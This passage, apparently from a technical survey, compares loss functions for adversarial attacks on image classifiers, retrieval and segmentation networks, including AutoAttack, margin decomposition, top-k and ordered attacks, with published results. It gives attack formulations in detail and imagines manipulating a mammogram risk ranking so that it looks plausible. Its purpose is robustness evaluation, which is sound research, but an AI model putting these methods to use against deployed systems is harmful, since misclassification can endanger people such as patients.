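There is also a targeted version for a chosen rival $t$:

$$L_{DLR}(t) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

The average of the third and fourth logits replaces the third because otherwise the loss would be constant whenever the target ranked third.

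### Results on 43 defended networks

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained to resist attacks that limit how much any pixel value can change. They used ordinary PGD, PGD with momentum, and their own variant, Auto-PGD (APGD). APGD starts with steps of twice the allowed pixel change and halves them when progress stalls, each time continuing from the best point so far. All attacks had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. Its first row shows the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often strongest.

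| | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of a quarter of the budget | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Much of cross-entropy's deficit comes from failures on a few networks. One network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but only 0.49% with untargeted DLR. That network alone could account for about two of the 5.5 points between the averages. The Atzmon network, on which cross-entropy stalled until the logits were rescaled, could account for almost another point.

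The margin and DLR differ less. On individual networks, the margin left accuracy up to 21% higher than DLR did and never beat DLR by more than 5%, so DLR mainly helps by preventing bad failures. The three losses hardly differed on networks trained against changes measured by $L_2$ distance.

Choosing targets helped more than choosing between these two losses. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted DLR attack with five restarts to a targeted DLR attack run once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On 24 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, targeting lowered robust accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by up to 12.5. The targeted attack's four extra runs probably explain only part of that gain. On MNIST, targeting made the attack slightly weaker more often than it made it stronger.

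AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD with untargeted cross-entropy
- APGD with targeted DLR, against nine classes
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also against nine classes
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses no gradients

AutoAttack counts an input as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. On all but one of 49 defended networks, it found lower accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. Compared with the best of the four attacks on the same network, targeted DLR left accuracy less than 12 points higher at worst, while FAB left it up to 59 points higher, Square Attack 70 and cross-entropy 89. Targeted DLR did worst on a network with a discontinuous output, where gradients are little help. It left accuracy at 32.34%, compared with 20.44% for Square Attack.

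Cross-entropy is still used partly because it does best against randomised defences, where it keeps lowering confidence in the true class. Croce and Hein left FAB out of most of their tests on such defences because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the correct label.

### Trying each rival in turn

Margin losses can also fail, even when the gradient is large and accurate. The usual margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but the attack may not be able to raise that class above the true class within the perturbation budget.

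*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* illustrates this with one input number and two rivals. With invented margins of $-1 + 0.5\delta$ and $-1 - 2\delta$, and $\delta$ again between −1 and 1, only the second rival can win. If an attack starts to the right of zero, the first rival has the larger margin, so the attack increases $\delta$ to 1 and stops with a margin of −0.5. Half the starting points fail this way, so at least one of two random restarts succeeds with probability 75%.

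The remedy, MultiTargeted, gives each restart a different rival $t$ and maximises only $z_t - z_y$. In the example, one run ends at −0.5 and the other at 1, so the attack always succeeds. With a restart for every rival, the same holds for any linear classifier and any convex set of allowed changes, because each margin is then linear and has no local maximum below its global one. The largest of several linear functions can have a local maximum at each end, as in the example.

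In a simulation with random linear classifiers, three classes and two restarts, PGD with the ordinary loss succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where a successful attack existed. The rate was 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes could overtake the true class. PGD failed more often when a smaller share of the wrong classes could overtake the true class, and an evaluator should expect that share to be small on a good classifier.

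There is no such guarantee for deep networks, but MultiTargeted did well on them. It cut accuracy to 44.03% on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues and to 53.07% on one trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. AutoAttack later reached 44.04% and 53.08% on the networks from the same two papers. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, MultiTargeted cut accuracy to 88.36%, but ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings lowered it slightly further, to 88.21%. MultiTargeted also needs more computation as the number of classes grows, so on large problems an attacker would try only the highest-scoring incorrect classes.

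### When one logit outweighs the other

MultiTargeted assumes that the right rival is enough. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe a failure that can remain even then. The gradient of the margin is the sum of two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's:

$$\nabla_x (z_j - z_y) = \nabla_x z_j + \nabla_x (-z_y)$$

If the two parts push a pixel in opposite directions, the larger one determines which way it moves. In their one-dimensional example, moving right lowers the true class's logit, while moving left raises the rival's. The true class's logit has the steeper slope at the starting point, so the attack moves right and stays in the correct class. The adversarial examples are on the left, where the rival's logit overtakes the true class's even though the true class's doesn't fall.

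To measure this, Ma and colleagues take only the pixels where the two parts of the gradient disagree. They add up the size of the combined gradient over the pixels where the rival's part is larger, do the same where the true class's part is larger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Four defended CIFAR-10 networks had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training.

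On those four networks, 20 steps of PGD that only raised the strongest rival's logit fooled the networks on more images than PGD on the full margin. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the attacks differed only in the loss. Lowering the true class's logit alone did about as well as cross-entropy on the imbalanced networks. That result also applies to RCE when a network's logits sum to zero, because RCE then reduces to the same loss. On the network with standard adversarial training, raising the rival's logit alone and lowering the true class's logit alone were both weaker than using the full margin. If that network's logits sum to zero, RCE would be a weaker test of its robust accuracy than the margin loss.

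Their attack, margin decomposition, spends its first 20 steps on one half of the margin and the remaining 80 on the whole. Successive restarts alternate between the two halves. The first stage supplies a starting point from which the full margin may lead somewhere better. They tested it on 17 defences for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. These are the robust accuracies for standard adversarial training and the four networks with high ratios:

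| | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | APGD, DLR | Margin decomposition | MultiTargeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 36.65% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 34.19% |
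| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 36.61% |

Margin decomposition beat every other untargeted attack on all 17 networks, by more than two points on six of them. The loss may not explain the whole advantage, because the attack's step size also shrank gradually from twice the budget, whereas PGD's stayed fixed. Margin decomposition was still not enough on its own, since AutoAttack lowered the second network's accuracy by another 8.6 points. A version that also targeted each rival class in turn was nearly level with targeted DLR on most networks and up to 1.5 points stronger on the imbalanced ones.

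Three of the four imbalanced defences use label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class. Ma and colleagues tested its effect directly by adding it to standard adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain of almost six points was an artefact of the attack. Label smoothing also raised an otherwise undefended network's accuracy under PGD by 10.86 points, but that network had no robustness under margin decomposition.

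### Changing the loss during a run

If each loss fails on different inputs, an attack can use more than one loss in the same run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) splits 100 PGD steps into equal stages and changes the loss between them. Each stage starts where the previous one ended.

They motivate this with a linear classifier on which the margin loss fails and cross-entropy succeeds. The classifier has two inputs and three classes. With the printed weights and starting point, the two rival classes have margins of −0.547 and −0.593. The first rival is closer in logits, but its boundary is farther away, at a distance of 0.72 compared with 0.50 for the second. The stated budget, an $L_2$ distance of 0.4, therefore contains no adversarial example, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. With a budget of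 0.6, the example works as they describe. The margin loss follows the first rival to the edge of the budget and gets stuck with a margin of −0.09. Cross-entropy gives the two rivals almost equal pushes at the start, moves mostly towards the second and crosses its boundary on the second step.

On 25 defended networks, attacks that switched from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss always lowered robust accuracy more than attacks that used either loss alone. The last two columns below give the average extra drop compared with the better of the two single losses.

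| | Networks | Cross-entropy, then margin | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.05 points | 1.39 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.81 points | 1.19 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 2.08 points | 2.29 points |

Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two formulas, and they find that switching to a substantially different loss makes the attack visit more distant points. The weights on the logits suggest a more specific reason. Cross-entropy spreads its weight over the rival classes early on, when the best rival is still uncertain, and the margin loss then concentrates on the rival that has emerged. The margin loss and DLR both concentrate their weight from the start.

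One of the 25 networks is a version of GAIRAT, the defence that looked robust until Hitaj and colleagues multiplied its logits by 10. This version kept 66.67% accuracy under cross-entropy, 60.40% under the margin loss and 59.69% under cross-entropy followed by DLR. The margin loss exposed the weakness without rescaling the logits, which fits the view that GAIRAT makes cross-entropy spread its push over too many classes.

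A three-stage attack that used cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, with the step-size schedule from margin decomposition, did better than margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks. The differences were at most half a point.

### The probability margin attack

A later loss measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* proposes

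$$L_{PM} = p_j - p_y$$

where $j$ is the strongest rival. Writing $g$ for the value of this loss, the weights on the logits are

$$w_j = p_j (1 - g), \qquad w_y = -p_y (1 + g), \qquad w_k = -g\, p_k$$

for every other class $k$. While the network is right, $g$ is negative and the other rivals get a small push upwards. On the clean husky photograph wolf gets 4% of the upward push, compared with 12% under cross-entropy. At the boundary $g$ is zero, and only the top two classes get any push, as under the Carlini-Wagner margin. After the crossing the other rivals get pushed down, and all the weights fade as the winner's probability approaches 1. In output A, the downward weight on husky is 0.013, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. The loss puts its effort near the boundary and nearly stops once the label has changed, so it should do little to lower the true class's rank.

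The weights also shrink when the network is very confident in the true class, so the loss has the same weakness to large logits as cross-entropy. The published tests use highly ranked adversarially trained networks and don't cover this weakness.

The full attack, the probability margin attack (PMA), takes its two stages from margin decomposition. It runs 25 steps on either $p_j$ or $-p_y$, then 75 on their sum. By default PMA does a single run, which starts with $-p_y$ in the published algorithm. The gradient of $-p_y$ points in exactly the same direction as that of cross-entropy, so default PMA is another attack that starts with cross-entropy and ends with a margin.

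The following averages come from its published results on 29 of the most robust networks available at the time. All rows except AutoAttack use 100 steps. MIFPE is cross-entropy computed after dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest.

| | CIFAR-10 (10 networks) | CIFAR-100 (8) | ImageNet (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.55% | 41.14% | 56.66% |
| PGD, DLR | 68.64% | 38.36% | 56.25% |
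| PGD, Carlini-Wagner margin | 68.58% | 38.21% | 55.63% |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.26% | 37.74% | 54.28% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 67.67% | 37.12% | 54.22% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.65% | 37.14% | 53.85% |
| Margin decomposition | 67.60% | 37.05% | 53.93% |
| PMA | 67.48% | 36.98% | 53.66% |
| AutoAttack | 67.40% | 36.82% | 53.54% |

Under plain PGD, the probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the Carlini-Wagner margin on every network. But MIFPE and alternating losses gave even lower average robust accuracy, so PMA's small lead over other single attacks is due in large part to its two stages. MIFPE, which rescales cross-entropy, also beats both kinds of margin on these averages, which complicates the case against cross-entropy.

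DLR does relatively poorly on ImageNet, where cross-entropy beats it on eight of the 11 networks under plain PGD. With 1,000 classes, the second- and third-largest logits may often be close together, and DLR then puts little weight on the true class.

PMA slightly beat AutoAttack on two of the ten CIFAR-10 networks and tied on a third. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack. PMA combined with a targeted APGD attack beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

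The speed made a test on a million web images practical. The images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the network's own prediction. By this measure, the robustness of five leading networks fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19%, probably because the web images differ from those the networks trained on. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* presents the drop as a gap between small and large evaluations, but test size can't be the cause, because AutoAttack measured robustness of only 16% to 18% on a random 10,000 of the same images. The choice of loss mattered more on the web images than on ImageNet's, with robustness 3.6 to 11.9 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy.

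### What current benchmarks use

The newer losses have not replaced AutoAttack. RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences, uses it as its standard test, and Antoniou and colleagues describe the usual practice as running AutoAttack and then, where needed, attacks designed for the particular defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls accuracy under AutoAttack the principal metric in robustness benchmarks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used it to rank 71 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still cites AutoAttack's results on the original 49 defences as evidence that published robustness is often inflated.

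Most current robust accuracy scores rely on two losses, untargeted cross-entropy and targeted DLR. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as the two APGD components of its tests. Some researchers also report separate results for PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, as in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026).

Other papers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, tested a quarter of the images and cut the steps from 100 to 40. It estimates that these changes make its accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. On the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, MIFPE, alternating losses, margin decomposition, PMA and AutoAttack give accuracies within 0.3 points of one another, so a shortcut of this kind can change a score more than the choice among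 these methods does.

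## Attacks that specify several of the top labels

A test of robust accuracy can stop once one other class outranks the true class. To keep "husky" out of a photo search's top three guesses, three other classes must outrank it. RCE, the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed, pushes the true class down the ranking without a target rank. Other attacks include the number of top places, $k$, in the objective. Some only remove the true class from the top $k$ places, while others also specify which labels fill those places and in what order.

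### Removing the true class from the top k

The true class leaves the first $k$ places exactly when the $k$-th largest pairwise margin turns positive. The Carlini-Wagner margin therefore has a natural top-$k$ version, which compares the true class with its $k$-th strongest rival:

$$L_{CW}^{(k)} = z_{[k]} - z_y$$

Here $z_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest logit among the rivals, so $k = 1$ gives the ordinary margin loss. The loss puts a weight of −1 on the true class and +1 on the rival currently ranked $k$-th.

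On the clean husky photograph, the rivals from strongest to weakest are malamute, wolf, teapot and airliner. With $k = 3$, the loss compares husky with teapot. Suppose the attacker could move the logits directly and followed each loss until husky tied with teapot for third place. The weights and final logits below are in the order husky, malamute, wolf, teapot, airliner.

| | Weights | Logits at the tie | Distance until the label changes | Distance until the tie for third |
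|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin | −1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −4, 13, 2, −4, −7 | 0.71 | 12.7 |
| RCE | −0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −2.2, 5.8, 3.8, −2.2, −5.2 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Top-3 margin | −1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 4, 2, 0.5, −7 | 1.41 | 6.4 |

The top-3 margin is the last to change the label, but it gets husky out of the top three in half the distance that the ordinary margin needs. No shorter route does so in this example, because malamute and wolf end up above husky without the attack having to push them up separately.

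Specifying $k$ can also work where RCE fails. In the earlier two-pixel example, RCE never pushed husky below second place. Like RCE, the top-$k$ margin with $k = 2$ starts by raising wolf, the weaker rival. After two steps wolf has passed malamute, so the weight moves to malamute and the attack starts raising both pixels, which puts husky last after eight steps.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, push towards $k$ boundaries at once. Their attack, kFool, extends DeepFool and, like it, treats the network as linear near the image. For each of $k$ rivals, kFool computes the direction $u_i$ that closes the gap fastest and the estimated distance $d_i$ to the boundary:

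$$u_i = \frac{\nabla_x m_i}{\|\nabla_x m_i\|_2}, \qquad d_i = -\frac{m_i}{\|\nabla_x m_i\|_2}$$

It then adds up the directions and takes the step

$$r = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|_2^2} \sum_i u_i$$

The attack repeats this until the true class is no longer among the top $k$. Because every $u_i$ has length 1, a rival whose logit responds strongly to the pixels doesn't dominate the direction. The algorithm takes the $k$ highest-scoring rivals, whose boundaries may not be the nearest, although Tursynbek and colleagues describe them as the nearest.

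kFool's step length can fall to zero before all the rivals overtake the true class. If the network were linear, a step would end where the distances $d_i$ add up to zero, counting a boundary already crossed as negative, with some rivals ahead of the true class and others still behind. In the two-pixel example with $k = 2$, one step takes wolf's margin to 2.9 and malamute's to −0.3. The two distances cancel, so the next step has zero length and husky stays second. Real networks curve enough to make an exact cancellation unlikely, and kFool nearly always succeeded in the published tests.

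Tursynbek and colleagues compared it with top-$k$ versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The size of the change is its $L_2$ length divided by the image's $L_2$ length.

| | Top-k Carlini-Wagner | Top-k PGD | kFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 3: success | 99.4% | 50% | 99.4% |
| Size of change | 0.94% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Seconds per image | 30.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, k = 5: success | 99.9% | 99% | 99.8% |
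| Size of change | 0.22% | 7% | 0.43% |
| Seconds per image | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

kFool is about 50 times faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack but needs changes about twice as large. The Carlini-Wagner baseline comes from work on ordered attacks, which also fix the labels that replace the true class. If Tursynbek and colleagues ran it in that form, it found smaller changes while solving a harder problem.

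The choice of $k$ largely determines how far kFool pushes down the true class. On MNIST, kFool with $k = 3$ pushed the true class out of the top three labels on 99.9% of images, but out of the top five on only 9%. Setting $k = 5$ raised the top-five figure to 99.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised it from 5% to 99.6%. kFool stops as soon as it reaches its goal, so an attacker who underestimates how many labels a system shows has to start again. RCE doesn't require the attacker to guess this number, but it offers no direct way to stop at a chosen rank.

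Pushing the true class out of the top $k$ also takes a larger change than pushing it out of first place. On ImageNet with $k = 5$, a version of kFool that limits the largest pixel change produced changes 2.5 times as long in $L_2$ norm as those from the matching version of DeepFool. With $k = 3$, the ratio was 2.0 on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training against top-1 attacks also made kFool's changes larger, so this training gives some protection against top-$k$ attacks.

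Tursynbek and colleagues also used kFool to build universal patterns, computing each on 10,000 ImageNet images and testing it on 40,000 others with a budget of 10/255. Their patterns had higher top-3 success than those from the older universal attack, which uses DeepFool. The rate rose from 66.0% to 67.2% on ResNet-18, from 68.8% to 73.2% on VGG-16 and from 80.3% to 85.5% on MobileNetV2. The gains are modest because the older patterns already removed the true class from the top three on most images.

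### Choosing the labels and their order

In an ordered top-$k$ attack, the attacker lists $k$ wrong labels, $t_1, \dots, t_k$, and tries to make the network rank them first, in that order. Zhang and Wu (2019) proposed the problem in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, after measuring where targeted attacks leave the true class. On ResNet-50, 270 steps of the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack left the true class at an average rank of 20, and in the top five on 50.5% of images. With 9,000 steps, the average rank was 2.6, and the true class stayed in the top five on 87.0% of images. The longer search finds smaller changes, so its images end up closer to the decision boundary. Ten steps of untargeted PGD pushed the true class down to rank 307, but with much larger changes to the images.

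Their baseline extends the Carlini-Wagner loss to a list of targets. In the later version, from Zhang and Wu's *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(0,\; \max_{j \notin \{t_1, \dots, t_i\}} z_j - \min_{j \in \{t_1, \dots, t_i\}} z_j\right)$$

For each $i$, the term stays positive until the first $i$ targets all outrank every other class. The 2019 version has $z_{t_i}$ in place of the minimum. Both versions reach zero at the same point, but they push the logits differently before then. Suppose the attacker wants teapot first and wolf second on the clean husky photograph. The 2019 version pushes teapot and wolf up equally. The later version puts all the upward push on teapot, because teapot has the lower logit of the two targets and so appears in both terms.

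Like the original loss with its cut-off, this loss ignores the true class once it has left the top $k$. Zhang and Wu's own attack, adversarial distillation, instead specifies a target output for every class. It gives target number $i$ a logit of $10 - 0.3(i-1)$. Every other class gets a logit of at most about 1, with higher logits for classes whose names are closer in meaning to the targets' names, as measured by GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. Softmax turns these logits into a target distribution $P^*$. If there were five targets and the other 995 logits were zero, the targets would get probabilities of 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, and the other classes would get 1.5% in total.

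The attack then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities $p$ are from $P^*$, together with the size of the change:

$$L_{AD} = \sum_{c} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{P^*_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{AD}}{\partial z_c} = p_c \left(\log \frac{p_c}{P^*_c} - L_{AD}\right)$$

When the network gives class $c$ too little probability relative to the target distribution, the bracket is negative and minimising the loss raises that class's logit. The factor $p_c$ shrinks the gradient for any class with very little probability, so the loss at first does little to raise a target that starts near the bottom of the ranking.

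Zhang and Wu tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets. They ran each attack with nine values of the constant that balances the loss against distance, using 30 or 1,000 steps per value. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50, with the average $L_2$ distance of successful attacks in brackets.

| | Extended Carlini-Wagner, 270 steps | Distillation, 270 steps | Extended Carlini-Wagner, 9,000 steps | Distillation, 9,000 steps |
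|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 99.9% (1.27) | 99.9% (0.70) | 100% (0.52) | 100% (0.47) |
| k = 2 | 99.4% (4.95) | 99.5% (1.94) | 100% (0.91) | 100% (0.70) |
| k = 5 | 29.3% (7.94) | 80.7% (5.13) | 100% (2.16) | 100% (1.35) |
| k = 10 | 0% | 0.2% (8.18) | 64.5% (5.99) | 98.4% (3.45) |

With distillation and 9,000 steps, specifying the top ten labels took a change seven times as large as specifying only the top one. Distillation needed smaller changes than the extended Carlini-Wagner loss throughout, but whether it also succeeded more often at $k = 10$ depended on the network. On AOGNet-12M, both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images after 9,000 steps and on about 12% after 900. For $k$ of 20 or more, both mostly failed even with 9,000 steps.

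The choice of labels matters as well as their number. With five targets and 270 steps, distillation succeeded on 99.9% of images when the targets were the five highest-scoring wrong classes and on 68.6% when they were the five lowest. The success rate of the extended Carlini-Wagner loss fell further, from 93% to 13.4%. This loss has no factor $p_c$, so that factor can't be the main reason why low-scoring targets are hard.

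### Ranking as a quadratic programme

Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, argue that both of these losses can disturb an order that is already right. In their example, a network has five classes and the attacker wants classes 2, 3 and 1 on top, in that order. The network currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right order, but the extended Carlini-Wagner loss only pushes class 4 down and the targets up, so the next step could produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The loss pushes the three targets up equally, so their order wouldn't change if the attacker could move logits directly. But the attacker changes pixels, and the same pixel change may raise class 1 much more than class 2.

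QuadAttacK treats the required ranking as a set of inequalities. In the example there are four:

$$z_2 > z_3, \qquad z_3 > z_1, \qquad z_1 > z_4, \qquad z_1 > z_5$$

An attack that specifies the top $k$ labels in order must satisfy $C - 1$ inequalities between logits on a network with $C$ classes, whatever the value of $k$. A larger $k$ makes these inequalities harder to satisfy together. With one target, raising its logit far enough satisfies all of them, whereas with ten, the logit of each target except the first must lie between two other logits.

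The inequalities are simple functions of the features $f$, the numbers that the network's last layer receives, because that layer is linear: $z = Wf + b$. At every step, QuadAttacK looks for the closest features that would produce the required ranking:

$$\min_{\hat f} \; \|\hat f - f\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(W \hat f + b) \ge \eta$$

Each row of the matrix $D$ holds one inequality, with a 1 for the class that should rank higher and a −1 for the other. Every gap must be at least $\eta$, which is set to 0.2. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The attack then takes one gradient step on the pixels to bring the image's features closer to $\hat f$ while keeping the change small, and solves the programme again for the new features.

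The programme uses the relationships between classes in $W$. If two targets have similar weights, one change to the features can raise both scores. The programme also keeps the parts of the label order that are already right, at least in $\hat f$. But there may be no image near the original with those features. The pixel step also still minimises a hand-designed loss, the distance to $\hat f$, although Paniagua and colleagues present the method as doing without one.

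They reimplemented the two earlier attacks and compared all three on 1,000 ImageNet images, using five random lists of targets for each. The table gives the mean success rate, with the $L_2$ distance in brackets. A dash marks a combination with no published result. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| | Steps | Extended Carlini-Wagner | Distillation | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, k = 1 | 30 | 99.8% (1.53) | 99.9% (1.48) | 99.9% (1.44) |
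| ResNet-50, k = 5 | 270 | 42.2% (3.35) | 95.0% (1.93) | 99.5% (1.61) |
| ResNet-50, k = 10 | 540 | – | 20.2% (4.53) | 99.9% (1.94) |
| ViT-B, k = 1 | 30 | 99.1% (1.45) | 99.0% (1.45) | 98.8% (1.52) |
| ViT-B, k = 5 | 270 | 10.7% (3.14) | 45.8% (3.07) | 75.3% (2.98) |
| ViT-B, k = 10 | 540 | – | 6.9% (4.56) | 98.0% (3.33) |

With one target the three attacks perform almost equally, so the quadratic programme helps only when there is an order to preserve. At $k = 10$ the difference is very large, but partly reflects speed. Zhang and Wu's distillation attack reached 98.4% on ResNet-50 with 9,000 steps, more than 16 times as many as in this comparison. All three attacks also had a short warm-up, after which the optimiser restarted, and Paniagua and colleagues report that this helped QuadAttacK most. With 60 steps, QuadAttacK still set the top 20 labels for 59.6% of images on ViT-B.

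One reason to control the order of the top labels is to avoid suspicion. Paniagua and colleagues imagine a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. For a patient at very high risk, an attack could make the tool rank "moderate" first, then "low", then "minimal", which would look more plausible than a ranking that jumps between extremes. Their experiments don't test this idea, because the target labels are random. One target list for a photograph of a lizard begins with sea cucumber, barrow and odometer, which is not a plausible set of guesses.

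*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduces RisingAttacK, a successor to QuadAttacK that works directly on the pixels instead of going through the features. The attack starts from the matrix that describes how each logit responds to each pixel, restricted by the required ranking. It extracts a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space from this matrix, then solves a series of quadratic programmes to find the best combination of them. In tests on four networks with lists of up to 30 labels, RisingAttacK consistently beat QuadAttacK on a score that combines success rate with the size of the change.

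All of these attacks need the network's gradients, but GSBA$^K$, a 2025 attack, needs only the scores that the network returns for each query. It finds an initial altered image on the boundary where the top $K$ labels change, then estimates the gradient there from further queries and uses the shape of the boundary to improve the image. It has an untargeted version and one that aims for chosen labels, and also works on networks that can assign several correct labels to one photograph.

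### Rankings without class scores

A retrieval system produces a ranking but has no classes, and therefore no logits. In visual place recognition, a robot or car works out where it is by finding the most similar photographs in a database with known locations. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a descriptor, and the system ranks the database photographs by the distance between their descriptors and that of the new photograph, called the query. The answer is correct if the top-ranked photograph was taken close enough to the query's location, for example within 25 metres, so several photographs may count as correct.

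Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attack this ranking with a score built from distances. Let $d_j$ now be the distance between the altered query's descriptor and that of database image $j$. The attacker raises

$$s = 0.1 + \min_{j \in \mathcal{R}} d_j - \min_{j \in \mathcal{W}} d_j$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of right images and $\mathcal{W}$ the five wrong images that were nearest to the clean query. Apart from the constant, this is the Carlini-Wagner margin with negative distances in place of logits. The score passes 0.1 when a wrong image becomes nearer than every right one. A top-$k$ version would compare the nearest right image with the $k$-th nearest wrong one, but Kira and colleagues attack only first place.

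They raise the score $s$ itself rather than $\max(0, s)$, because $\max(0, s)$ is flat when the right image leads by more than 0.1, so using it would leave the system's most confident answers unchanged.

The attack used 20 PGD steps with a budget of only 1/255. On four benchmarks, it cut the share of queries for which a correct image ranked first to zero for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2% for BoQ, both leading models. Kira and colleagues checked success against the full database, so restricting the score to five wrong images could not distort the measured success rate.

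Their defence puts rank into the loss more directly. The rank of a right image $i$ is one plus the number of wrong images that are nearer to the query, just as the true-class rank is one plus the number of positive margins. Replacing each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth S-shaped function $\sigma$, which rises from 0 to 1, gives a rank with a usable gradient:

$$\tilde r = 1 + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{W}} \sigma\left(\frac{d_i - d_j}{\tau}\right)$$

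The training loss penalises the soft rank when it exceeds a chosen $K$, here 1. With $\tau = 0.05$ the soft rank stays close to the true rank, but its gradient is strong only for wrong images that are almost exactly as near as the right one. A larger $\tau$ would spread the gradient over more wrong images but approximate the rank less accurately.

Training SuperVLAD with this loss and a term that keeps its descriptors close to the original ones raised average accuracy under a stronger attack at 2/255 from 0% to 46.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean queries from 84.2% to 71.9%. The soft rank may have contributed little. In the one direct comparison, which used the nearest correct image as $i$, a plain margin loss with a cut-off had the same average accuracy under attack on the validation data as the soft-rank loss, 42.1%.

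## Image segmentation, where many pixels share one budget

An attack on an ordinary image classifier tries to change one label. A semantic segmentation network instead classifies every pixel, for example as road, pavement or pedestrian. A photograph in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so the network makes more than two million classifications. The attacker usually tries to make as many of them as possible wrong with a single perturbation.

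The attacker can't design the perturbation for each pixel separately. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that the network classifies each pixel from a wide area around it, and that these areas overlap. The gradients for two pixels may point in opposite directions. Pushing a misclassified pixel further into the wrong class can therefore keep another pixel correctly classified, whereas extra steps after success in a single-label attack at worst waste computation.

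Researchers score these attacks by pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that keep their correct label, and by mean intersection over union (mIoU). To compute mIoU, they divide the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labelling assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then average the results over all classes. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

### Two pixels and one input

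The obvious loss is the sum of the cross-entropies of all the pixels. Each pixel then gets the same total push as a single image, $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that pixel's true class. The pixels that are already most wrong therefore have the most influence on the next step, and confidently correct pixels have almost none. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) give this as the reason cross-entropy works badly in attacks on segmentation, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*.

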